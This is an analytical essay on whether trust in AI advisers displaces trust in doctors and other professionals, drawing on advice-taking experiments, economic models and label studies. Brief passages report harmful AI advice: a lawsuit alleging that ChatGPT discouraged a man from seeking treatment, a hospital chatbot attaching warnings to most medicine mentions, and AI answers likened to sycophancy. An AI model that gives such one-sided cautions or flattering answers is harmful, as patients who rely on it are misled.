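# Trust in AI Advisers and Human Professionals: Does One Displace the Other?

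## What trust, reliance and substitution mean

People who need advice about health, money, work or the law can now ask an AI system as well as a doctor, financial adviser, careers counsellor or lawyer. CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people a week turn to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for health advice. Research on trust in AI and human advisers examines how people judge the two, whose recommendations they act on, and whether trusting one more leads them to trust the other less.

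Suppose a patient's blood test shows high cholesterol. Her doctor recommends a statin, a drug that lowers it, but a chatbot with the same results suggests changing her diet for three months and then retesting. She cannot check either recommendation herself, and she puts off the statin. She may think the chatbot knows better, but she may also dislike taking pills, or the doctor's next free appointment may be five weeks away. Only the first explanation has much to do with trust, and an observer who sees only her choice cannot tell which is correct.

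### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on an adviser whose advice one cannot fully check. This definition follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, in which the person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to someone they can only partly monitor. Trustworthiness is a property of the adviser, and in the same model it consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, add that people can overlook these qualities in an adviser or see them where they are absent. Reliance is behaviour, such as seeking advice, following it or changing an answer because of it.

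Everett and colleagues review evidence that trust and reliance do not always match, although the usual account is that people who perceive an adviser as trustworthy come to trust it and then act on its advice. Some people report trusting an AI system but still do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. Others use systems they say they distrust. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after hearing from either.

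People also rely on advisers for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) describes work by Hüholt and Szech in which participants faced moral choices that affected real donations. They delegated those choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently because doing so let them shift responsibility. The patient with high cholesterol might follow her doctor for a similar reason, since her family will accept "my doctor told me to" as an excuse if things go badly.

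Some philosophers object that people cannot trust a machine and can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. They argue that trust presupposes goodwill or a sense of obligation in the other party, and an AI system has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people still treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the number five". Whether trust in a chatbot crowds out trust in a doctor depends on the attitudes people hold, even if some of them rest on a conceptual mistake.

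Experimental economists often use "trust" to mean the behaviour itself, because they can observe and pay for behaviour. Irlenbusch adopts this usage but warns that acts such as disclosing data or accepting a recommendation mean little unless we know the incentives and information behind them. The usage is risky when studying how trust in one adviser affects trust in another, because a patient can rely less on her doctor without changing her opinion of the doctor.

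### The standard advice experiment

Most laboratory evidence on reliance comes from one procedure, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system. A participant estimates some unknown quantity, receives another estimate as advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers summarise the result as the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

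weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which someone first answers 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight is 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38. The final answer is thus an average that gives the advice a weight of 0.38 and the person's first answer a weight of 0.62. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it outright.

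People usually give advice less weight than their own view. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which the average weight on advice was 0.39, whereas two equally accurate estimates would call for a weight of 0.5. The average describes few individuals, because their weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. If 45 percent of participants ignored the advice, 32 percent split the difference and 23 percent adopted it, the average would also be 0.39. A higher average in a later experiment might therefore mean that fewer people ignored the advice, while everyone else behaved as before.

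The weight also depends on the setting, so a weight measured in one setting carries over poorly to another. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied 49 contestants on a Norwegian television game show who could ask for advice at three points of their choosing, with up to about $10,000 at stake over the game. The contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58. Choosing when to ask, facing hard questions and playing in front of a national audience may each have raised the figure, but the study can't separate their effects.

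### What can be scarce

When a person starts consulting a second adviser, three things can run short: influence over the decision, the time and money needed to consult advisers, and trust.

The weights a person gives to different opinions in a single decision sum to one, so giving weight to a new opinion leaves less for the others. Suppose a patient guesses that her risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 6 percent, and her doctor puts it at 18 percent. If she weights both figures equally, her estimate becomes 12 percent, and the doctor's weight is one half. If a chatbot then puts the risk at 9 percent and she weights all three figures equally, her estimate becomes 11 percent. The doctor's weight falls to one third, even though she thinks no worse of the doctor than before.

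A patient could make room for the chatbot by giving less weight to her own guess, without reducing the doctor's influence. People seem reluctant to do that. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (2007), asked students to date historical events and then showed them two estimates that supposedly came from other people. In their revised answers, the students gave their first estimates an average weight of 0.71, leaving 0.29 for the two pieces of advice combined. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If that holds for doctors and chatbots, a second adviser will take most of its influence from the first. But this evidence comes from trivia questions and anonymous advisers, and a patient may well defer to a doctor far more than a student defers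 to a stranger.

When there are two advisers, researchers can no longer work out the weights from a single answer. The patient who ends at 11 percent may have weighted all three figures equally, or she may have ignored the chatbot and moved five twelfths of the way towards her doctor's figure. To separate the two advisers' influence, researchers need many answers from the same person and a statistical model of how those answers vary.

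Even when measured well, the weight people give to advice can be a misleading measure of how much they trust its source. In the same experiment, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave each student one piece of advice close to the student's first answer and another three times as far away. The students were told nothing that made either source look better, yet the nearer advice generally had more influence. A patient who already hoped to avoid pills could therefore give the chatbot more weight than the doctor if its advice was closer to what she wanted, even though she trusts the doctor more.

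People may consult an AI because time, money or appointments are scarce. Weinstock (2026), in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, describes opening her blood results one weekend. Her level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was 203.73 micrograms per litre, and anything above 150 counts as high. She asked ChatGPT because her doctor was offline, which does not imply a low opinion of the doctor.

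Economists call two advisers substitutes if using one reduces the use or value of the other, and complements if using one increases it. A chatbot that explains a harmless test result may make a doctor's appointment unnecessary, while one that flags a worrying result may lead the patient to book one. Either can happen without changing the patient's trust in the chatbot or the doctor, so a fall in visits to doctors is weak evidence of a fall in trust.

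Trust itself would be scarce only if trusting one adviser more meant trusting the other less. Logic doesn't require this. The patient can think that her doctor and the chatbot are each right nine times in ten, or that neither is worth listening to. When they contradict each other about the statin, at most one of them can be right, so she can't be confident in both recommendations. She can still trust both advisers in general. Whether people do trust one adviser less when they come to trust the other more is a question of psychology that only observation can answer.

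### Displacement, independence and spillover

Trust in two advisers can be related in three ways. Under displacement, gaining trust in one adviser lowers trust in the other, or losing trust in one raises trust in the other. Under independence, people judge each adviser on its own record. Under spillover, trust in both rises or falls together.

An experiment can distinguish between these hypotheses by changing one adviser's reputation and measuring trust in the other. Suppose one group learns that the chatbot made a serious error, while a comparison group reads about something irrelevant. Both groups then rate their trust in the chatbot and in the doctor from 1 to 7. The ratings below are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

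| Group | Trust in the chatbot | Trust in the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| No error reported | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Error reported, under displacement | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Error reported, under independence | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Error reported, under spillover | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The doctor scores higher than the chatbot in every row, so a survey finding that people trust doctors more than AI is compatible with all three hypotheses. A widening gap does not distinguish them either, because the gap grows from 1.5 points in each case, even under spillover, where the doctor also loses trust. The informative comparison is between the doctor's ratings with and without the error.

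Survey questions can also force a trade-off between trust in AI and trust in professionals. If respondents must say which adviser they trust more, or divide 100 points between them, they can favour one only at the expense of the other. Separate ratings avoid this, but correlations between them can be hard to interpret. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England between a general tendency to trust other people and a general tendency to trust automation. This may reflect spillover, or only that some people are more trusting than others. The same person could still lose trust in her doctor as she gained trust in a chatbot.

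Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran experiments on trust in sources of health information. Their 2,951 American participants read about a public health agency, a fictional news site hostile to the mainstream, and a fictional sports blog. Some then read that one of these had made a serious error, and everyone rated all three. The researchers distinguished two forms of displacement. If people simply need information from somewhere, every other source should gain trust when one fails. If they are taking sides, only the failed source's opponent should gain trust, and trust in the sports blog should not change.

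Trust fell in the source that had erred and did not rise in its competitors, as independence predicts. In several cases it fell in all the sources, which is spillover. One correlational result was instead consistent with substitution, since people who saw a source as politicised trusted it less and its competitors more. In a thesis on the same experiments, Dawson also suggests that partisan outlets may compete for trust over a longer period than a single session can capture. News outlets are a loose analogy for a doctor and a chatbot, so experiments that give people a human adviser and an AI adviser together test the question more directly.

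If the doctor and the chatbot disagreed about the statin and the chatbot turns out to be wrong, the patient also gains evidence in the doctor's favour. It would then be reasonable for her to trust the doctor more, an inference that formal models of two advisers can make precise. Her increased trust would not show that trust is a limited resource. A clearer test would use a chatbot error on a matter about which the doctor had given no opinion.

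### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance, which means relying on an adviser when its advice is good and not when it is bad, matters more than how much people trust the adviser. Irlenbusch uses this idea to organise a survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026 on privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and efficiency, and concludes that people have no general tendency to shun algorithms or to defer to them.

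The survey includes cases of both under-reliance and over-reliance. Under-reliance means rejecting useful advice despite credible evidence that it is good. When Awuah and colleagues tested AI for screening teachers in Ghana, full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations. Over-reliance means following advice despite evidence against it. Chevrier and colleagues found that participants followed deficient advice more often from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. The harm can be much greater outside the laboratory. A Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against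 OpenAI claims* (2026).

More trust does not fix this, because how much a patient relies on an adviser is separate from how well she chooses when to rely on it. AI systems are now very good at diagnosis, while doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026). Suppose a doctor and a chatbot disagree 100 times, and one of them is right each time. Fifty disagreements concern diagnosis, and the chatbot is right in 35 of them. The other fifty concern treatment, and the doctor is right in 35 of those. A patient who always follows the chatbot gets 50 right, as does one who always follows the doctor, and one who tosses a coin can expect 50 as well. A patient who follows the chatbot on diagnosis and the doctor on treatment gets 70 right, although she relies on each adviser half the time, as the patient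 with the coin does on average. A campaign that persuaded her to trust the chatbot on everything would reduce her correct answers from 70 to 50.

People also choose an adviser with the alternative in mind. In a recruitment experiment that Irlenbusch reviews, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci told some job candidates that an AI would evaluate them. Completed applications rose among women by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Irlenbusch suggests that the women may have expected human recruiters to be biased, without thinking the AI especially fair. People can therefore rely more on a machine because they distrust the humans it would replace. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the machine is less biased.

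Displacement would often be a failure of calibration. A patient who trusted her doctor more because a chatbot had made an unrelated mistake would be giving the doctor unearned trust. Spillover can also be a failure, if the patient trusts the doctor less because of an error the doctor had no part in. But if the chatbot erred by repeating a faulty medical guideline that the doctor also uses, spillover is warranted, because the patient has good reason to doubt them both.

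## Economic theory of advice from two sources

A patient who wants to rely on a doctor and a chatbot in proportion to their quality needs a way to combine their advice. Economists model each recommendation as a noisy measurement of the truth and ask how a careful reasoner would average them. With a few additions, the same models can show how a doctor might respond to the chatbot and what the patient should conclude when the two disagree.

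### Weighting advice by precision

The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so estimates that usually land close to the truth have high precision. Let the patient's own guess about her ten-year risk of a heart attack have a typical error of 6 percentage points, and her doctor's estimate a typical error of 3. The variances are 36 and 9. If the errors are unrelated and she puts a weight w on the doctor, the variance of her average is

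(1 − w)² × 36 + w² × 9

This is smallest at w = 36 ÷ 45 = 0.8. The doctor's precision, 1/9, is also four fifths of the total precision, 1/36 + 1/9. For any number of estimates with unrelated errors, each estimate should get a weight equal to its share of the total precision. When the errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives the same weights.

The patient has to use the precision she perceives, which may be wrong. Set the precision of her own guess to 1, and let d and c be the perceived precision of the doctor and the chatbot relative to it. If she hears only the doctor, her final estimate is

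(own guess + d × doctor's figure) ÷ (1 + d)

If she also consults the chatbot, it becomes

(own guess + d × doctor's figure + c × chatbot's figure) ÷ (1 + d + c)

When all three opinions seem equally precise, d and c are both 1, and the doctor's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as in the earlier heart-attack example. The doctor loses influence even though d is 1 in both formulas. Influence is therefore rival (one opinion gains it only at another's expense), even when trust in one adviser doesn't reduce trust in another.

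The doctor's loss of influence depends on t = c ÷ (1 + d), the chatbot's influence divided by the combined influence of the doctor and the patient's own guess. Consulting the chatbot divides the doctor's weight by 1 + t. A patient with d = 4 gives her doctor a weight of 0.8, and a chatbot that seems just as good (c = 4) cuts this to 0.44. In the model, the weight on her own guess shrinks by the same factor, whereas the students in Yaniv and Milyavsky's study favored their first answers.

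### Advice that anticipates AI

A doctor who knows that patients consult chatbots might adjust their advice accordingly. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out the best recommendation for an adviser who wants the client's final estimate to land on a target. The target may be the truth as the adviser sees it, or something more self-serving. The adviser can predict the AI's answer, for instance by asking it the same question, but must speak before knowing whether the client will consult it, which she does with probability p. The client takes all advice at face value and forms her estimate as a weighted average, giving more weight to more precise information.

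To minimise the expected squared distance between the client's estimate and the target, the adviser should state

target + (target − client's guess) ÷ d + k × (target − AI's figure)

The middle term makes up for the weight the client gives her own guess. The last term is what Liu and Sinchaisri call counteraction, in which the adviser leans away from the AI's figure to offset its pull. Its intensity is

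k = (1 + 1/d) × pt ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

With equal precisions, d = 1 and t = 0.5. If the client has a 50 percent chance of consulting AI, then p = 0.5 and k = 0.5 ÷ 1.625, or about 0.31. Suppose a doctor believes a patient's risk is 18 percent, the patient guesses 6 percent, and the chatbot says 9 percent. The doctor's best statement is 18 + 12 + 0.31 × 9, or about 32.8 percent. Most of this exaggeration would occur without AI, since the doctor would say 30 percent to a patient who never used a chatbot.

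| What the doctor does | Figure stated | Patient's estimate without AI | Patient's estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the honest figure | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| Assumes she will not consult AI | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| Allows for a 50 percent chance | 32.8 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
| Assumes she will consult AI | 39 | 22.5 | 18 |

Counteraction grows with p, but it rises and then falls with t, peaking at t = 1 ÷ √(1 − p). When t is low, the AI has little influence for the doctor to offset. When t is very high, the AI dominates the estimate of any patient who consults it, so further exaggeration by the doctor would barely move her estimate and would still mislead patients who heard only the doctor. For p = 0.5 and d = 1, the peak is at t = 1.41, where the AI gets 59 percent of the weight when the patient consults it and k reaches 0.41. By t = 5, where the AI gets 83 percent, k has fallen to 0.27.

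The adviser's remaining loss depends on uncertainty about the client. A doctor who knows what the patient will do can bring her estimate to exactly 18 percent, as the second and fourth rows show. Otherwise, the doctor has to give both kinds of patient the same figure, which leaves one with an estimate that is too high and the other with one that is too low. The expected loss is largest at p = 1 − 1 ÷ (t + 2), which is 0.6 when t is 0.5. Advisers should therefore find it harder to steer clients when a little over half of them use AI than when all of them do. In the model, a doctor can easily remove the uncertainty by asking whether the patient has consulted a chatbot, provided the patient answers truthfully.

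The loss also grows with t, so it depends partly on what clients think the AI knows. Suppose the patient believes that half the uncertainty about her risk comes from personal details that the chatbot can use and the doctor cannot. In Liu and Sinchaisri's extension for private information, t then rises from 0.5 to 0.83, even though she thinks the doctor is no less competent in general.

All of this depends on clients taking advice at face value. A patient who knew the doctor's rule could work backwards from 32.8 to 18 percent. She would then average 18 with the other figures and get 12 or 11 percent, just as if the doctor had been honest, and the doctor would be tempted to exaggerate more. A patient who merely suspects exaggeration might treat the doctor as less precise. If d falls from 1 to 0.5, the doctor's best statement rises from 32.8 to 46.8 percent, which gives her more reason for suspicion.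 An honest doctor would lose influence over her too. AI could therefore damage trust in professionals, but because professionals exaggerate in response to it, not because people have a limited amount of trust to give.

Professional ethics and the risk of a lawsuit are reasons to doubt that many doctors would go so far. When Liu and Sinchaisri add a penalty for exaggeration to their model, the best statement moves back towards the honest one. Their forecasting experiment used recommendations set in advance, so it tests how clients combine advice, not whether professionals distort it.

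### What disagreement does to belief

In these models the patient's opinion of each adviser never changes, but a real patient may well revise it when the doctor and the chatbot contradict each other. For example, suppose she asks both a yes-or-no question, such as whether she needs a statin. Each adviser is either reliable, which means always right, or a guesser, which means right half the time. The patient thinks the doctor is reliable with probability 0.9 and the AI with probability 0.5. She has no prior view about the statin and assumes the advisers' errors are independent.

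On these beliefs, the doctor has a 0.95 chance of being right and the AI a 0.75 chance, because even a guesser is right half the time. If the two disagree, the patient has reason to trust the AI less. A reliable AI would disagree with the doctor only if the doctor were wrong, which has a probability of 0.05, while a guessing AI would disagree half the time. Disagreement is thus ten times as likely if the AI is a guesser, so the odds that it is reliable fall from 1:1 to 1:10, a probability of 0.09. Disagreement also lowers trust in the doctor, but by less. A reliable doctor would disagree with the AI a quarter of the time and a guessing doctor half the time, so the odds that the doctor is reliable halve from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 0.82.

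| What the patient has learned | Chance the doctor is reliable | Chance the AI is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| They agree | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| They disagree | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| They disagree, and the AI proves right | 0 | 0.67 |
| They disagree, and the doctor proves right | 0.95 | 0 |

A patient who judges each adviser on its own record can still appear to show spillover or displacement. She trusts both advisers less when they disagree and more when they agree, which looks like spillover. If the AI then proves right, her trust in the doctor falls and her trust in the AI rises, which looks like displacement. Once she knows the correct answer, however, she learns nothing more about one adviser from the other's opinion. She would think the same of the doctor if she had never asked the AI and had discovered the error some other way.

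Trust in the doctor falls to zero only if reliable advisers never err. If they are instead right nine times in ten, a disagreement in which the AI turns out to be right lowers trust in the doctor from 0.9 to 0.64 and raises trust in the AI from 0.5 to 0.64. Surveys before and after would show the patient going from trusting her doctor much more to trusting both equally. Researchers could easily mistake this for evidence that trust is scarce.

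When the AI and the doctor disagree and the patient never learns which was right, she loses far more trust in the AI, because she is in effect using the doctor's advice to test it. She will trust a new adviser less after it contradicts an established one, even when the new adviser is right, and her trust will recover only if she finds out that it was.

### When the advisers share their errors

The averaging rule and the example assume that the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If the doctor and the AI repeat the same guideline, they will agree even if it is wrong, so their agreement should reassure the patient much less.

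The evidence suggests that doctors and language models share some errors but far from all. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. The physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases, but in only 30 to 38 percent of the cases a given model had missed, depending on the model. If the errors were independent, the second figure would also have been about 51 percent, so the cases the models missed were harder for physicians too. The models were of GPT-4's generation, and the overlap may be different now.

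Language models share many more errors with one another than people do. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when both models in a pair were wrong on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and more accurate pairs did so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built from difficult real patient cases, all seven AI systems failed 11 of 32 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them chose the same wrong option. A patient who checks one chatbot's answer against another's therefore gains little independent information.

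A second opinion can be worse than none if the person receiving it ignores the errors it shares with the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a human decision-maker, such as a physician, who receives an AI recommendation. The human and the AI each average a number of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The same mathematics fits a patient who takes her doctor's opinion to a chatbot. If her own guess, the doctor's opinion and the chatbot's are equally precise, and the doctor already has half of the chatbot's clues, the chatbot adds only a third of the precision it would add if its clues were all new. She should give her own guess a weight of 3/7 and each adviser 2/7. If she wrongly treats the advisers as independent, she will weight all three opinions equally and be too confident in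 the result. In this example, once the overlap exceeds three quarters, counting the shared clues twice leaves her worse off than if she had not asked the chatbot.

Two advisers with different information can be more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of true cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one is available and flags the patient, the chance that she is ill is 6.5 percent, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag her independently, the chance is 83 percent. The two are complements because the AI makes the doctor's opinion more useful. A better AI is not necessarily a better complement, since it may improve mainly at interpreting information the doctor already has.

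### Learning whom to trust without feedback

The patient could settle her opinion of the two advisers only because one of them proved right. Clients often never learn which adviser was right. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists distinguish search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect beforehand, from experience goods such as wine, whose quality they discover afterwards. Professional advice is often a credence good, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, attribute this to the expert knowing more than the customer about what the customer needs. A patient who takes a statin for ten years and has no heart attack can't tell whether she would have had one without it.

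People who cannot judge advisers by results may judge them by their own reasoning instead. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who never observe the truth but see how often each source agrees with their own conclusions. These people know that their reasoning is noisy but wrongly believe that it is unbiased. The model is about politics and the news, but the mechanism applies to any advice that people cannot check.

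In the simplest version, a person estimates a source's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the truth, by dividing its correlation with her own conclusions by the accuracy of her own reasoning. For example, a patient's reasoning about medicine might have an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 against taking pills. Her doctor has an accuracy of 0.8 and no bias, while a chatbot has an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.8 against pills. The doctor's correlation with her conclusions is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The chatbot's is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18, where the second term comes from their shared bias. Dividing both by 0.2, she credits the doctor with an accuracy of 0.8 and the chatbot with 0.9.

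Her small bias matters because her own reasoning is so poor. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.8, she would put the chatbot's accuracy at 0.6 and prefer the doctor. A chatbot could realistically be biased against pills. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave hospital patients in China a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 70 percent of its mentions of ordinary medicines but to only 3 percent of its mentions of diagnostic tests.

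The patient in this example scores each source separately, so the chatbot's high score does not lower the doctor's. But if she can consult only one source at a time, she will choose the one she trusts more. She then uses the chatbot instead of the doctor, even though she trusts the doctor no less than before. Consulting both would not necessarily correct her mistake. Gentzkow and colleagues find that people can disagree about as much when they all see a wide range of sources as when they see only sources that share their bias.

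In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge with some private information hears from an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. The more precise her information, the more likely she is to identify the expert and learn from the expert's advice. A second adviser may therefore widen the gap between informed and uninformed clients. In extensions of the model, the quack shifts towards moderate answers that the judge will find plausible, which the paper compares to sycophantic answers from AI systems. Elaborate debate between the two advisers does not help her identify the expert, as long as the expert is already telling the truth.

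### Disciplining the professional or replacing the visit

Clients who cannot judge what they need are easy to exploit. An expert can do too little, do more than necessary, or charge for work he never did. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studies this with a standard laboratory market. Clients are equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. The client gains 10 if the expert solves her problem and 1.6 if she stays out of the market.

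Honest treatment costs 4 on average and creates a net value of 6 per client. Without any rules, a selfish expert would give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the price of the expensive one. That creates a net value of only 3, because half the clients' problems go unsolved. Competition pushes the price down to 3, and a client who expects this still enters, because the expected benefit of 5 minus the price of 3 leaves 2, which is more than the 1.6 from staying out. If experts are legally obliged to solve the problem, the predicted price is 5 and the client gains 5.

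Clients in this market must accept the expert's recommendation, and an AI second opinion would let them walk away. In one example, an expert charges 3 for a cheap treatment and 7 for an expensive one. The expert earns a profit of 1 by treating a client's small problem honestly, and 5 by giving her the cheap treatment but billing her for the expensive one. If she leaves whenever she discovers the deception, honesty is more profitable only when her chance of discovering it is more than 80 percent. With an AI that catches 90 percent of false bills, she would have to check at least 89 percent of the time. If the expert could overcharge by only 1, a chance of discovery just over 50 percent would be enough. AI therefore deters cheating best where prices or rules already limit what experts can gain by it. False alarms weaken this effect because they also drive clients away from honest experts.

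Evidence that better-informed clients discipline experts is mixed. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which letting customers diagnose their own problem did not improve outcomes, but online ratings did. This may be because a bad rating loses an expert future customers as well as the present one. In the Chinese hospital, Chen and colleagues found that patients' access to a chatbot reduced prescribing and increased testing, and that prescribing fell more among doctors who had prescribed most heavily. But the doctors did not change how they treated patients without access. The changes also match the chatbot's own bias, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot prevented overtreatment or simply passed that bias on to doctors.

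Having an AI agent act for the client may not help much. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) let copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, play both experts and clients. Over 16 rounds, most AI clients learned to enter the market, but they looked at how low the prices were and ignored the markups that would have revealed an expert's incentive to cheat. Fraud continued unless the researchers instructed the expert agents to give weight to fairness or total welfare. An agent that only has to check one diagnosis has an easier task, so the study is weak evidence against using AI for a second opinion.

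AI replaces a visit to a professional when it makes staying out of the market worth more to the client than the visit. In the market without rules, if an AI raises the value of staying out from 1.6 to 3, the client will pay an expert at most 2. That only covers the cost of the cheap treatment, so the market closes. Where experts are liable, she gains 5 by visiting one, so she still goes. In this model, the first professionals to lose clients to AI are those whom clients expect to cheat. An observer would see people leaving professionals for AI, even though they distrusted those professionals before AI was available.

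Replacement can also lower the quality of the advice that remains. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007), in *Experts vs. Discounters*, study experts who must spend effort on a diagnosis while competing with discounters who cannot diagnose. Clients can take the expert's diagnosis and buy the treatment from a discounter, so experts may withhold their advice. Chatbots could have the same effect as discounters. A lawyer who relies on drafting fees to cover the cost of assessing a case has less reason to assess it carefully if clients then use a chatbot to draft the documents. Charging separately for the assessment would reduce the problem.

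Erlei's experiments with human clients test replacement more directly, because a language model takes the expert's place. Without liability, clients were generally less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. That changed when human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model, choose its objective and have that objective disclosed to clients. Experts whose models put total welfare ahead of profit then took clients from human experts and from AI experts with selfish objectives. Efficiency also rose, but the gains disappeared when clients could not see the objective. Clients moved to the AI because they had learned its objective, without needing a new reason to distrust human experts.

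## Experiments that give the same advice under a human or an AI label

The human and AI experts in Erlei's laboratory markets differed both in how they behaved and in what clients thought of them. Label experiments separate these two differences. Researchers give all participants the same advice and randomly assign them to be told that either a doctor or an AI wrote it. Any systematic difference in how the two groups rate or follow the advice must therefore come from the label.

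In the averaging model, the label changes how precise a patient thinks the adviser is, while the adviser's figure stays the same. Suppose she guesses that her risk of a heart attack is 6 percent, and an adviser puts it at 18 percent. If she settles on 12 percent when she thinks the adviser is a doctor and 10 percent when she thinks it is a chatbot, her weights on the advice are 1/2 and 1/3, which means she treats the doctor as twice as precise as the chatbot.

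Many studies collect ratings instead, usually on scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. To compare results across scales, psychologists divide the difference between two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and call the result Cohen's d. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.3 means a random person from the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group 58 percent of the time, and a d of 0.9 means this happens 74 percent of the time.

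People may infer several things from the word "doctor", including years of training, a licence that can be revoked and some concern for the patient, and this design doesn't show which of them matters. It also removes real differences in quality, because both labels are attached to the same text. If a chatbot writes clearer answers than a busy doctor, these experiments miss any effect of that clarity on trust.

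### Aversion, appreciation and the unique patient

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the first term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's or a person's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to lose more confidence in the model than in the person after seeing mistakes, which doesn't imply that people distrust algorithms from the start.

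In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them a number described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The number was the same under both labels, but participants moved further towards it when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because these participants had not seen the algorithm err and the human alternative was not a professional. Logg and colleagues also tested national security experts, who discounted the algorithm's advice and became less accurate as a result.

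Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that people preferred human medical care to automated care even when the two were equally accurate. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine overlooks what is unique about each patient. Consistent with this explanation, people who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted AI care more, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised. It also disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

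All three papers came out before ChatGPT. A patient can tell a chatbot about her diet, her job and her fear of pills, and it will mention them in its answer. The uniqueness explanation might therefore apply less to chatbots than to the systems people imagined in 2019.

### Medical advice from language models

People still preferred doctors' advice after chatbots arrived, although the gap is modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short online exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. They attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers on seven-point scales. They rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the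 AI's (d = 0.28) and more empathic (d = 0.27), but no easier to understand. A second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, found the same pattern on five-point scales. Participants also said they would be less willing to follow advice that involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

Participants rated advice labelled as coming from a doctor working with AI 0.29 standard deviations less reliable than advice labelled as a doctor's, about the same gap as for advice labelled as coming from AI alone. This is hard to reconcile with what Longoni and colleagues found about AI in a supporting role. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* similarly reports that 1,276 adults rated doctors as less trustworthy if they used AI. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted all the answers that Reis and colleagues used, and a physician edited and checked them, so the label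 that named both a doctor and AI was the only accurate one.

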